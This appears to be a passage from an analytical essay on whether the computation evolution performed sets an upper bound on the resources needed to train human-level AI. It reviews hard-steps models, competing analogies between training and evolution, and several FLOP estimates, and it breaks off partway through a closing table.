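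The number of recent hard steps is even more limited. If there were five hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that any of the other four also fell within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one hard step in that period. They acknowledge that the model treats steps as permanent, although an extinction could undo one. They think this has only a modest effect at plausible rates of catastrophe.

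### Snyder-Beattie and colleagues on how hard the steps were

The number of hard steps doesn't show how hard each one was. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate each step's difficulty with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. One version of their model has three transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and human intelligence.

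They did not assume even an order of magnitude for the average wait for each transition, so they gave equal starting weight to every power of ten between about five minutes and 10^19 years. They then compared these waits with the fossil dates and corrected for observers existing only on planets where all the transitions occurred.

Before the dates were taken into account, 27% of the probability lay on values that gave a planet like Earth a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence, and afterwards only 0.2% did. The dates rule out very short waits, because the transitions on Earth took so long, but not very long ones, because all long waits would lead to much the same history on planets where intelligence evolves.

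This makes the result depend heavily on the longest wait the model allows. If the limit is 40 billion years instead of 10^19 years, 10% of the weight goes to chances of intelligence above one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call a limit that low unrealistic. But they acknowledge that the data can't determine how much weight extremely long waits deserve, so the very pessimistic figures largely reflect the starting assumptions.

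They matter even less for AI, because only the last of the three transitions concerns brains. If life or eukaryotes almost never appear, civilisations are rare, but that doesn't make AI harder to build, because developers already have computers and don't need to evolve a cell.

### The reassessment by Mills and colleagues

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence is quick to evolve because he could think of no reason why humans should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues, who study the history of the Earth and planets around other stars, think the obvious reason is that the Earth was unfit for animals like us for most of its history.

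They concentrate on oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. On this view, humans appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

Mills and colleagues also doubt that an event which seems to have happened only once must be improbable. Other instances may have left no trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago,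 nobody would know they had existed. The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from doing so, as humans may have done to their rivals.

They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. The rise of oxygen could itself have been a lucky event. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence could evolve only after oxygen rose, and it still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion. So the geological account removes Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps, but it can't rule them out.

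It does tighten the limit on the number of recent hard steps. If the period in which humans could evolve began 400 million years ago and will end 1.1 billion years from now, only 27% of it has passed. By the same formula as before, a planet that completes all the hard steps would finish this early 27% of the time if that period contained one hard step, 7% of the time if it contained two and 2% if it contained three.

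### How much the selection effect could add to the ceiling

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* discusses what this means for an estimate like Cotra's. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a very large number, a true upper bound would also have to include the computation on the planets where it didn't. In the discussion, one commenter tries to estimate how much this would raise the bound, using a rough probability of 10^−20, taken from Hanson's work on alien civilisations, that a planet produces intelligence in the time it has.

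Rerunning evolution on 10^20 planets would multiply the computation by 10^20, but running one planet for longer can take much less. With *N* hard steps, the chance of success rises with the *N*th power of the time, so raising that chance by a factor of 10^20 takes only 10^(20/*N*) times as long.

| Hard steps | Extra computation | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 orders of magnitude | 10^61 |
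| 2 | 10 orders of magnitude | 10^51 |
| 5 | 4 orders of magnitude | 10^45 |
| 10 | 2 orders of magnitude | 10^43 |

The comment concludes from Hanson's estimate of about ten steps that the correction is fairly small, but the formula works only if the time available is short compared with the average wait for every step. If one step accounted for nearly all the improbability and the rest were only slightly hard, the correction would be close to 20 orders of magnitude however many steps there were. The timing evidence can't rule this out, because slightly hard steps and almost impossible ones take about equally long on planets where every step occurs.

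However, the correction should count only the steps that developers have to repeat, so Cotra's figure needs no correction if the improbable step was the origin of life. Another participant in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests widening the range of estimates by about one order of magnitude in each direction. This is a guess, and the participants don't agree on a figure.

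### Where the luck could still be

In his slides, Shulman sets out the three main possibilities consistent with the evidence. The first is that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once there are nervous systems. If so, premise 2 holds for the part of evolution that matters to AI, and the ceiling needs little correction.

Or the wormlike ancestor may, by great luck, have had neurons that could scale up into large, intelligent brains. Developers would then need a design with the same property, but they could study the brains of living animals instead of searching blindly. Shulman notes that in this case human-level AI might follow mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI with little warning.

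The worst case for AI is a hard step between apes and humans, which the forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues for. It suggests that human intelligence combines an "easy" part, which selection can improve gradually, with a "hard" part that appeared by extraordinary luck in an ape-like ancestor. Designing the hard part from scratch might be computationally intractable, in which case engineers would have to copy it from the human brain. The post gives no proof, and its author concedes in the comments that human-level AI could be feasible even if the general problem is intractable. Lancaster's evidence that human brains differ from other apes' brains mainly in having more of the same neurons makes a separate hard part less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

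So evolution gives good reason to think that human-level AI is possible, and some reason to think that getting most of the way there doesn't take extraordinary luck, but it doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. Even if intelligence evolves easily, premise 3 still needs evidence about how well engineers' own search methods work.

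## The view that training takes a different route from evolution

No company that trains large models breeds populations of simulated animals. Many people who build or study these models think nobody will ever need to, but they disagree about why. Some think human researchers do the work in AI that evolution did for animals, some think gradient descent does it, and others think very little of that work is necessary. Each view leads to a different expectation about the resources required.

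### Researchers in evolution's place

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, disputes a common picture of how AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) will arrive. In this picture, an automated search such as gradient descent produces a mind, much as natural selection produced the brain. The search does the design work instead of the programmers, so they have little idea how the mind works. Once finished, the mind runs without the search, just as a person can answer a hard question without any further evolution.

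Byrnes doubts that all of this will hold at once. He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write. In this comparison, running that code to train a network corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained network corresponds to an adult. The engineers, rather than any process inside the computer, take the place of evolution.

His main reason is that automated search suits programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for anyone to write. For example, a program that labels photographs runs thousands of times a second and has to capture a lot of detail about things like the shape and colour of trucks. A learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks in a single run, but its principles are simple and general, such as that things often consist of other things. So people can invent learning algorithms, whereas an automated search would need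 a full training run to test each one.

Cotra puts a human lifetime of brain activity at 10^24 FLOP, so her total for evolution equals 10^17 lifetimes. A search that tried a billion learning algorithms for one lifetime each would need 10^33 FLOP, two million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If researchers could find a good algorithm in a thousand full-length attempts, they would need 10^27 FLOP, twice the Grok 4 estimate. Nobody knows how many attempts it would take, but people can work out why an attempt failed, and they can try most ideas at a small scale first.

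Byrnes argues that automated search is a bad way to get learning algorithms, and points out that people invented every well-known one. He admits that GPT-3 is an awkward case, because gradient descent on text prediction produced a network that can pick up a new task from a few examples, using a procedure nobody wrote. He doubts that AGI can rely on this sort of learning alone, and expects it to keep changing its parameters while it works so that it can build on something it understood a few minutes earlier. But models have since become much better at building on earlier steps without any change to their parameters, which weakens his argument.

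It is also unclear how simple the human learning algorithm is. In a December 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested that evolution may have built much of its complexity into loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces. Different brain areas could have different loss functions that switch on at different stages of development, giving the brain a curriculum. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a related theory from Byrnes, in which one part of the brain learns during life, while another, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and rewards that direct the learning.

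Byrnes expects developers to ignore most of the hardwired part and write their own rewards, starting with whatever is easy. If Marblestone is right that those specialised loss functions are a large part of why people learn so quickly, models built without them will need more training.

### What evolution threw away

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope also compares training with learning within a lifetime, but he emphasises what happens afterwards to what was learned. He argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly gain abilities in many areas at once, as humans seem to have done when they developed civilisation. His explanation of the human case is also relevant to the resources training needs.

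Most animals lose what they have learned when they die, and only a slight shift in the population's genes carries over. Humans began to pass on knowledge by teaching each other, so each generation could start with some of what the last one knew.

Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns passes into culture, that leaves about 126,000 updates for every one by selection.

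This calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably does more, but he has no measurement, and a generation of selection changes the frequency of many genes across a whole population. Even if one generation of selection did as much as 1,000 brain updates, culture would still be about 126 times faster. The two would be equal only if a generation did as much as 126,000 updates. Pope also counts a single brain, though a culture draws on what many people learn.

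Each update in a training run starts from the network that the previous update left, so learning is not lost to death as it is in evolution. Developers therefore do not need evolution's arrangement, in which billions of learning steps lead to one small change in the next learner, though they have tried milder versions of it. One well-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation for its inner loop, which learns each task, as for its outer loop, which adjusts the starting network. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

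Pope therefore expects developers to put most of their computation into one large run and very little into a search over designs. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and he doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4 took as much computation as the final run. Research has become expensive since then. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with a co-founder of OpenAI, Patel cites public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. That money covers many projects, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of one model. The estimates suggest that the human outer loop is a large part of the total cost, though it costs far less than a billion times as much as a run.

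Companies do throw some learning away, because they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that reusing earlier training would save little computation, because each new leading model uses so much more than the last. If every model took ten times the computation of its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest.

A harder problem for Pope is that evolution's waste explains only part of why evolution took so long. A crow and a human can each learn for twenty years, but only the human will learn algebra. The difference comes from the brains they start with, which selection produced. So a developer who wants to skip the outer loop of selection needs another way to get a good starting point.

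### Gradient descent in evolution's place

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, AI researcher Jacob Buckman identifies that source as gradient descent. He compares a person's learning with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the instructions and examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

Buckman bases this comparison on the ways training differs from human learning. Pre-training uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Teaching a network a new skill by gradient descent takes a large set of examples and can ruin skills it already had, whereas people can learn from one explanation and don't suddenly lose what they know. Buckman thinks these differences, which many researchers see as defects, are to be expected if pre-training plays the role of evolution. Evolution also drew on a vast amount of experience and was slow to absorb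 anything new. A model in use is more like a person, since it can learn a skill from a few examples in the prompt.

Byrnes's comparison and Buckman's lead to different expectations about how much training networks need. If Byrnes is right, a network that needs trillions of words to learn a language has a worse learning algorithm than a child has, and a better algorithm could need far less training. If Buckman is right, the trillions of words are needed only once, to build a learner that should then pick up new skills with little further training. Buckman doesn't expect building the learner to take as many resources as evolution used, because backpropagation calculates directly what selection can only approximate.

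Buckman points out two weaknesses in his comparison. Large language models have more parameters than the human genome has letters, and at the start of a conversation a model already knows far more than a newborn baby. Pre-training seems to give the network a great deal of knowledge that people have to learn for themselves.

In-context learning is also an odd match for a lifetime of learning. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with the early OpenAI researcher, Patel compares how much a model stores per token during training and while reading a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of parameters for each token. When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and the model may learn much less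 than it stores. Karpathy likens what is in the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. People have both, but they also spend years turning what is in working memory into long-term memory. A model that learns only in its prompt loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, unless it saves notes to read next time.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these views. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he places pre-training and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He says networks need more data than people partly because they start with random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain regions are already connected to the right inputs and outputs.

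Patel then asked why, if models can learn so well from a prompt, companies pay for practice environments that teach them to use particular office programs. The question also applies to Buckman's view, since new skills should take little extra training once pre-training is over. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects practice on many tasks to have the same effect, so that developers won't need an environment for every skill. He called the gap between how much data people and models need a puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter.

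| | What does evolution's job | What corresponds to a person's learning | What follows for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Researchers who write the learning algorithm | The training run | The cost of one run times the number of full attempts; better algorithms make each run cheaper |
| Pope | Very little, mainly small tuning experiments | The training run, with nothing lost at death | Most computation goes into one large run |
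| Buckman | Gradient descent | Learning within the prompt | A large one-off payment, then cheap new skills |
| Amodei | Partly pre-training and reinforcement learning | Partly the same training, partly the prompt | No definite prediction |

Amodei's version fits the facts best, but largely because it rules out so little. A process somewhere between evolution and a childhood could take anywhere from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

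### Copying what evolution produced

*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) focuses on where the training data come from, which plays little part in any of these comparisons. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution encoded a powerful starting point for its brain in its DNA. If it had to learn to run by trial and reward alone, it would begin by twitching its muscles at random and wouldn't get very far.

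A large network needs a starting point too, because a reward gives far too little information to set billions of parameters from nothing. Karpathy says developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they have an enormous stock of documents from the internet. Pretraining on these documents, which he calls "our crappy evolution", gets a network to the stage where reinforcement learning can work. He calls the resulting networks ghosts because they are imperfect copies of what people have written and did not develop as animals do.

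At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on a system that was supposed to learn, without that starting point, to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such systems on top of language models, and they work much better.

This is the most direct answer to the argument that evolution's search is too large to repeat. Evolution has already done the search, and people have written down much of what came of it. It also makes luck less of a worry, because even if human intelligence was an accident that happens on one planet in 10^1000, it happened here, and developers can copy from the result. But the success of language models doesn't show that finding a mind from scratch takes little computation, because these models depend on text by people whose brains had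 already evolved.

### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel objected that pre-training and evolution produce different things. Pre-training fills a network with facts, but since a genome can't list the brain's connections, evolution gave people something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge than to knowledge itself.

Karpathy partly agreed, telling Patel that pre-training does put in knowledge, but that the network also develops general procedures for spotting and completing patterns as it learns to continue so many kinds of text. In-context learning is one of these procedures. Karpathy would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects it makes models rely too heavily on what they remember. He calls what would be left a "cognitive core".

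Karpathy also mentioned research on how in-context learning works. The researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line, followed by the first number of a new pair, and the network had to supply the second. They found similarities between its method and gradient descent, as if the network were running a small training process of its own. He thinks this may be part of what happens in large models but says nobody knows.

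If he is right, Patel's distinction is less sharp than it looks, because pre-training also produces something that learns. Patel himself suggested that this might rescue the analogy. But the learner that gradient descent produces as a by-product of training a model to predict text could still be much more limited than the one evolution produced, which can go from infancy to running a company.

### Sutton's case against imitation

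Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that developers should not start from human data. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so it has no standard of its own by which its outputs are right or wrong. He also thinks that knowledge has to be about something the learner can check, so he rejects the idea that pre-training gives a network useful initial knowledge.

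Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning on top of pre-training, and argued that they surely had the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton replied that mathematics mostly involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. Sutton's claim about initial knowledge still seems too strong. A language model may have no goal of its own during pre-training, but developers can add one later, and what the network learned from text makes it far more likely to succeed sometimes and so earn a reward.

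Sutton also argues that animals learn about their world by trying things and seeing what happens. Squirrels don't go to school, he says, and no animal gets a list of correct actions to copy. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt takes so many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could reason them all out, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but he regards imitation as a small addition to the trial and error that humans share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

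Karpathy's zebra example is a problem for this argument. A squirrel learns from experience, but with a brain that evolution has adapted for climbing trees and finding nuts, so it isn't evidence that a system could learn as well from a blank start. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned Go without any human games, as AlphaGo Zero did, and beat an earlier program that had used them. But Karpathy considers Go a very simple, closed world, practically a harder version of noughts and crosses, and finds it difficult to see what the real-world equivalent would be.

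Of the approaches in this debate, Sutton's therefore has the most difficulty avoiding the amount of trial and error that evolution needed. Without human data, his learner needs either a very good design from researchers or an enormous amount of experience. However, an AI could learn about the world once and be copied, while every child has to learn about it again. Sutton thinks this advantage would matter much more than learning from people. Pope likewise notes that what an AI learns need not be lost at death.

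Sutton may still be right about where the field is heading. In his experience, methods built on human knowledge do well at first but later lose to methods that can use more computation and experience. Human text is finite, as Sutskever also stresses. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company building systems that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

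Patel later compared human data with fossil fuels, which will run out but were still a sensible way to build an industrial economy. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors of the kind Sutton wants. On that view the two routes don't compete, and human data only has to last until systems can learn well without it.

### What the record leaves out

Human data can replace evolution's search only for abilities that it records well enough. Language is the easiest case, because text is a direct record of it. People also write down the results of programming and mathematics, though they usually publish the finished proof and throw away the failed attempts. Developers can fill that gap with reinforcement learning, since a computer can check whether an answer is correct or a program runs.

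Sight leaves a good record too, because a camera captures much of the light that would reach an eye. But the record doesn't include whatever lets people learn from so little visual data. Sutskever remembers recognising cars when he was five, well enough to drive, he thinks, although he had spent most of his time at home and had seen few of them. He suspects that evolution prepared people well for sight, hearing and movement, which were useful to their ancestors for many millions of years. That would help explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

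The record of movement is much poorer. A video of a foal getting to its feet shows where its legs go, but not the signals to its muscles, the pressure on its hooves or its sense of balance. Little is written about these skills either, because nobody needs written instructions for standing up. This offers a second explanation for Moravec's paradox. People have had the least reason to write down the skills that evolution spent longest refining, so a system that learns from documents will be weakest at them. In November 2025 Sutskever said that robots could become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation, but that a robot that learns new skills in the real world as quickly as a person seemed very far off.

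Motivation is harder to judge. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy counts fear, anger and disgust among the ready-made survival rules that selection gave animals. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever infers that emotions may act as part of a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell before the game ends that something went wrong.

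People have written a great deal about their feelings, so a network might pick up something similar from text, and Sutskever doesn't rule this out. He also thinks a system can learn without a value function, only more slowly. If so, lacking one would make training more expensive but not impossible.

The main thing models lack may be people's ability to learn. Sutskever argues that evolution can't have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, yet people learn them from far less data than models need. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning. The argument is weaker for language, which he also mentions, because language is much older than writing and selection may have had time to shape the brain for it. Mathematics may also draw on older abilities, such as a sense of number, which elephants also have.

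If there is such a general learning method, books are a poor source for it, because they record what people learned but very little about how their synapses changed while they learned it. Either gradient descent will produce a comparable method as a by-product of predicting text, as Karpathy thinks it has begun to do, or researchers will have to invent one, as Byrnes expects. Sutskever says he has ideas about how to do it but won't discuss them in public. He takes human learning as proof that it is possible, but adds that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case the same method could need far more computing power.

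## How much computation evolution performed

Nobody can measure how much computation evolution performed. Every published figure comes from multiplying a few rough quantities, so the calculation is easy to redo.

### Cotra's worms

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals' brains perform each second. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9×10^16 seconds, and rounds this to 10^16.

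For the computation per second she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she takes 10^21. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she gives each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. The total is then

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate leaves out larger animals. She infers that tiny brains did most of the computation for most of history, and assumes that their numbers stayed about the same throughout. A human brain does as much computation as 100 billion worms, and seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7×10^24 FLOP/s, close to the worms' 10^25. But before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who would have performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' figure.

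Varying only the worm population across its range gives estimates from 10^40 to 10^42. Cotra says she did not investigate her inputs very thoroughly and spent less time on this part of her study than on the other biological comparisons.

### Shulman and Bostrom's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead. They start with 10^19 insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assume every insect has as many as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, mammals and everything else, for a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any time.

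They then work out how fast a computer would have to be to simulate those neurons for a billion years within a single year. It has to run a billion times faster than life, so the speed is

10^25 neurons × the cost of one neuron in FLOP/s × 10^9.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model. Multiplying each speed by the 3.15×10^7 seconds in a year gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's.

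| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, cheapest case | 1 | 10^34 | 3×10^41 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| Many compartments, costliest case | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4×10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom should be 10^34. A low end of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one FLOP every 1,000 seconds. All the neuron models they list need more than that, so the published low end seems to be a mistake.

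The slip affects their claim that another century of faster computers would not close the gap. They estimated that computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years, which adds up to about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, so a century of progress would have taken it to about 10^31, the low end of the published range. With the corrected figure, the claim holds for the whole range.

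The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is also very close to Cotra's total. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3×10^23 neurons in total, at roughly 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 33 times as many neurons and, at the low end, a thirty-third as much computation for each. Both estimates come to 10^25 FLOP/s for all the animals on Earth, and the totals differ by a factor of three because they use different lengths of time. With even the very simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total is 3,000 times Cotra's.

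### Estimates from sunlight

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, works out how much computation the energy that Earth receives could support, instead of counting animals. He uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it comes to 3×10^−21 joules. *Bits per Joule* gives the same figure.

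Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out Erdil's steps. Earth's energy budget is about 4×10^24 joules a year, nearly all of it sunlight. Erdil first divides this by the minimum at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, and gets 10^47 erasures a year. He then makes four reductions:

- two orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
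- two to three because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum
- two to three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution.

This leaves Erdil with about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the total could be from 10^43 to 10^46. His choice of 10^45 is towards the high end, which is sensible for an upper limit, and in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* he calls it "sufficiently big to be safe".

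The human brain provides a check on Erdil's third reduction. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) suggests that the brain's true computing power is between 10^15 and 10^19 bits per second. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7×10^21 bit erasures a second at Landauer's minimum. The brain therefore falls short of the limit by a factor of 700 to 7 million, and Erdil's four to five orders of magnitude are in the middle of that range.

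One commenter on Erdil's post objects to calling brains inefficient. The commenter argues that brains and chips consist mostly of wiring and that sending signals along it unavoidably takes energy, so a formula for a single ideal switch overestimates what any real machine could do. If that is right, Erdil still needs to make his reduction, but for a different reason than the one he gives.

Ahuja and Schmidt then revise the estimate. They did the work part-time over two months in a 2023 mentorship programme and posted it as a draft that they had not polished or fully checked. Instead of Landauer's minimum, they use the energy a person uses per FLOP. One version divides the brain's power by its FLOP/s, and the other uses the whole body's power, estimated from how much a person eats. They reason that a joule of sunlight must yield less computation on average than a joule in a human being, because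 much of the sunlight only warms the air and ground. If so, treating all the energy as though people had used it should overestimate the computation and so give a safe upper limit.

| Method | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used by the brain | 2×10^36 | 9×10^37 | 6×10^40 |
| Energy used by the whole body | 2×10^35 | 2×10^37 | 2×10^40 |

Both upper bounds are a little below Cotra's 10^41, so if they are correct, her figure is slightly too high. But the bounds are hard to reproduce. The formula in the accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy per FLOP. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, the 4×10^33 joules Earth receives over a billion years would yield 2×10^47 FLOP, about three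 million times the published bound.

So the published bounds must include some other very large reduction, such as counting only a tiny share of the sunlight. Some reduction is certainly justified, because plants and algae store only about a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, and animals can't live on more than that. This lowers the upper limit to 2×10^44 FLOP, even if every animal spent all its food on a brain as efficient as a person's. Getting from there to 6×10^40 requires an estimate of how much food animals eat and how much of it their nerves use. That may well be possible, but the estimate would be about as uncertain as Cotra's count of worms. The energy method therefore supports a ceiling within a few orders of magnitude of hers, and doesn't show that 10^41 is too high.

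### Ancestors or all animals

Cotra describes her typical worm as the "average ancestor", but very few of those 10^21 worms could have been ancestors of humans. Living nematodes are distant cousins of humans. At any given time, the ancestors of humans belonged to one species, or to a few that interbred.

Counting only that line makes the total much smaller. Suppose it always consisted of a billion animals with brains like a mouse's. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so assume each brain performs 10^12 FLOP/s. Over 600 million years, they would perform 2×10^37 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of Cotra's total. Ten million individuals with fully human brains would perform only 2×10^36 FLOP over the six million years since the split from chimpanzees, and this is a generous estimate because early members of the line had smaller brains.

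Animals that died without offspring still belong in these sums, because selection works by comparing them with the ones that bred. Whether other species belong depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who reran evolution from a nerve net would not know which of thousands of species would lead to people, so they would have to keep many of them going. Other species were also the predators, prey and rivals that made a better brain useful. A programmer might replace them with something simpler, but running the replacement would be part of the computation needed to simulate a world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra leaves this computation out.

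### Neurons or all of life

Shulman and Bostrom cite two computer scientists who disagree about whether to count the roughly three billion years of evolution before the first neuron. Shane Legg thinks the important ideas for AI are in the structure of nervous systems, so a rerun of evolution could start with neurons. Eric Baum thinks evolution did some of the useful work earlier, by finding a way to organise the genome that makes later searching more productive. Programmers who start with neurons would have to supply that organisation themselves.

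The choice greatly changes the total because single-celled life is abundant. About 5×10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. If each counts for one FLOP per second over 3.5 billion years, the total is 5×10^47 FLOP, five million times Cotra's figure. The rate of one FLOP per second is arbitrary, and faithfully simulating a cell's chemical reactions would take far more.

The same problem arises inside animals. Cotra concedes that for early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. If a worm has 1,000 cells and modelling the chemistry of each takes a million FLOP/s, one worm needs 10^9 FLOP/s instead of 10^4, and Cotra's total rises to 10^46 FLOP. Nobody knows how much computation a cell really requires, or how much of its chemistry a simulation could skip. The blog post that counted atoms arrived at 10^60 FLOP,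 but Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is too low for an atom-level simulation, because the post allows only one FLOP per atom per second.

### Selection for intelligence or all selection

Evolution rarely selected for intelligence, partly because of the energy that brains use. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain may also take longer to mature, and that in very dangerous environments an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Evolution is also inefficient in ways unrelated to an animal's surroundings. It keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it can't use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one.

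Each life tests the whole animal at once, so there is no separate set of animals to leave out of the total. Multiplying the total by the share of selection that favoured intelligence would therefore be wrong. A less noisy test would reduce the computation needed. If chance differences in the number of offspring were a tenth as large, selection could act on the same small advantage with a hundredth as many animals.

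Shulman and Bostrom think a programmer who avoided evolution's inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they have no basis for saying how many, and mention 5, 10 and 25 as possibilities. Cutting Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 FLOP, and cutting it by 10 leaves 10^31. Cutting it by 25 would leave 10^16, which a single modern AI chip performs in a few seconds, so a reduction that large could only make sense for one of the much higher totals. For example, it would bring the most detailed simulation in Shulman and Bostrom's range down to 4×10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

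Cotra also expects that smaller populations and less noisy measures of fitness would reduce the computation the search needs. She subtracted nothing for this, using what she calls "an easy fudge" to roughly offset what she had left out, such as DNA and the forerunners of neurons.

| What counts | Assumption | Total (FLOP) |
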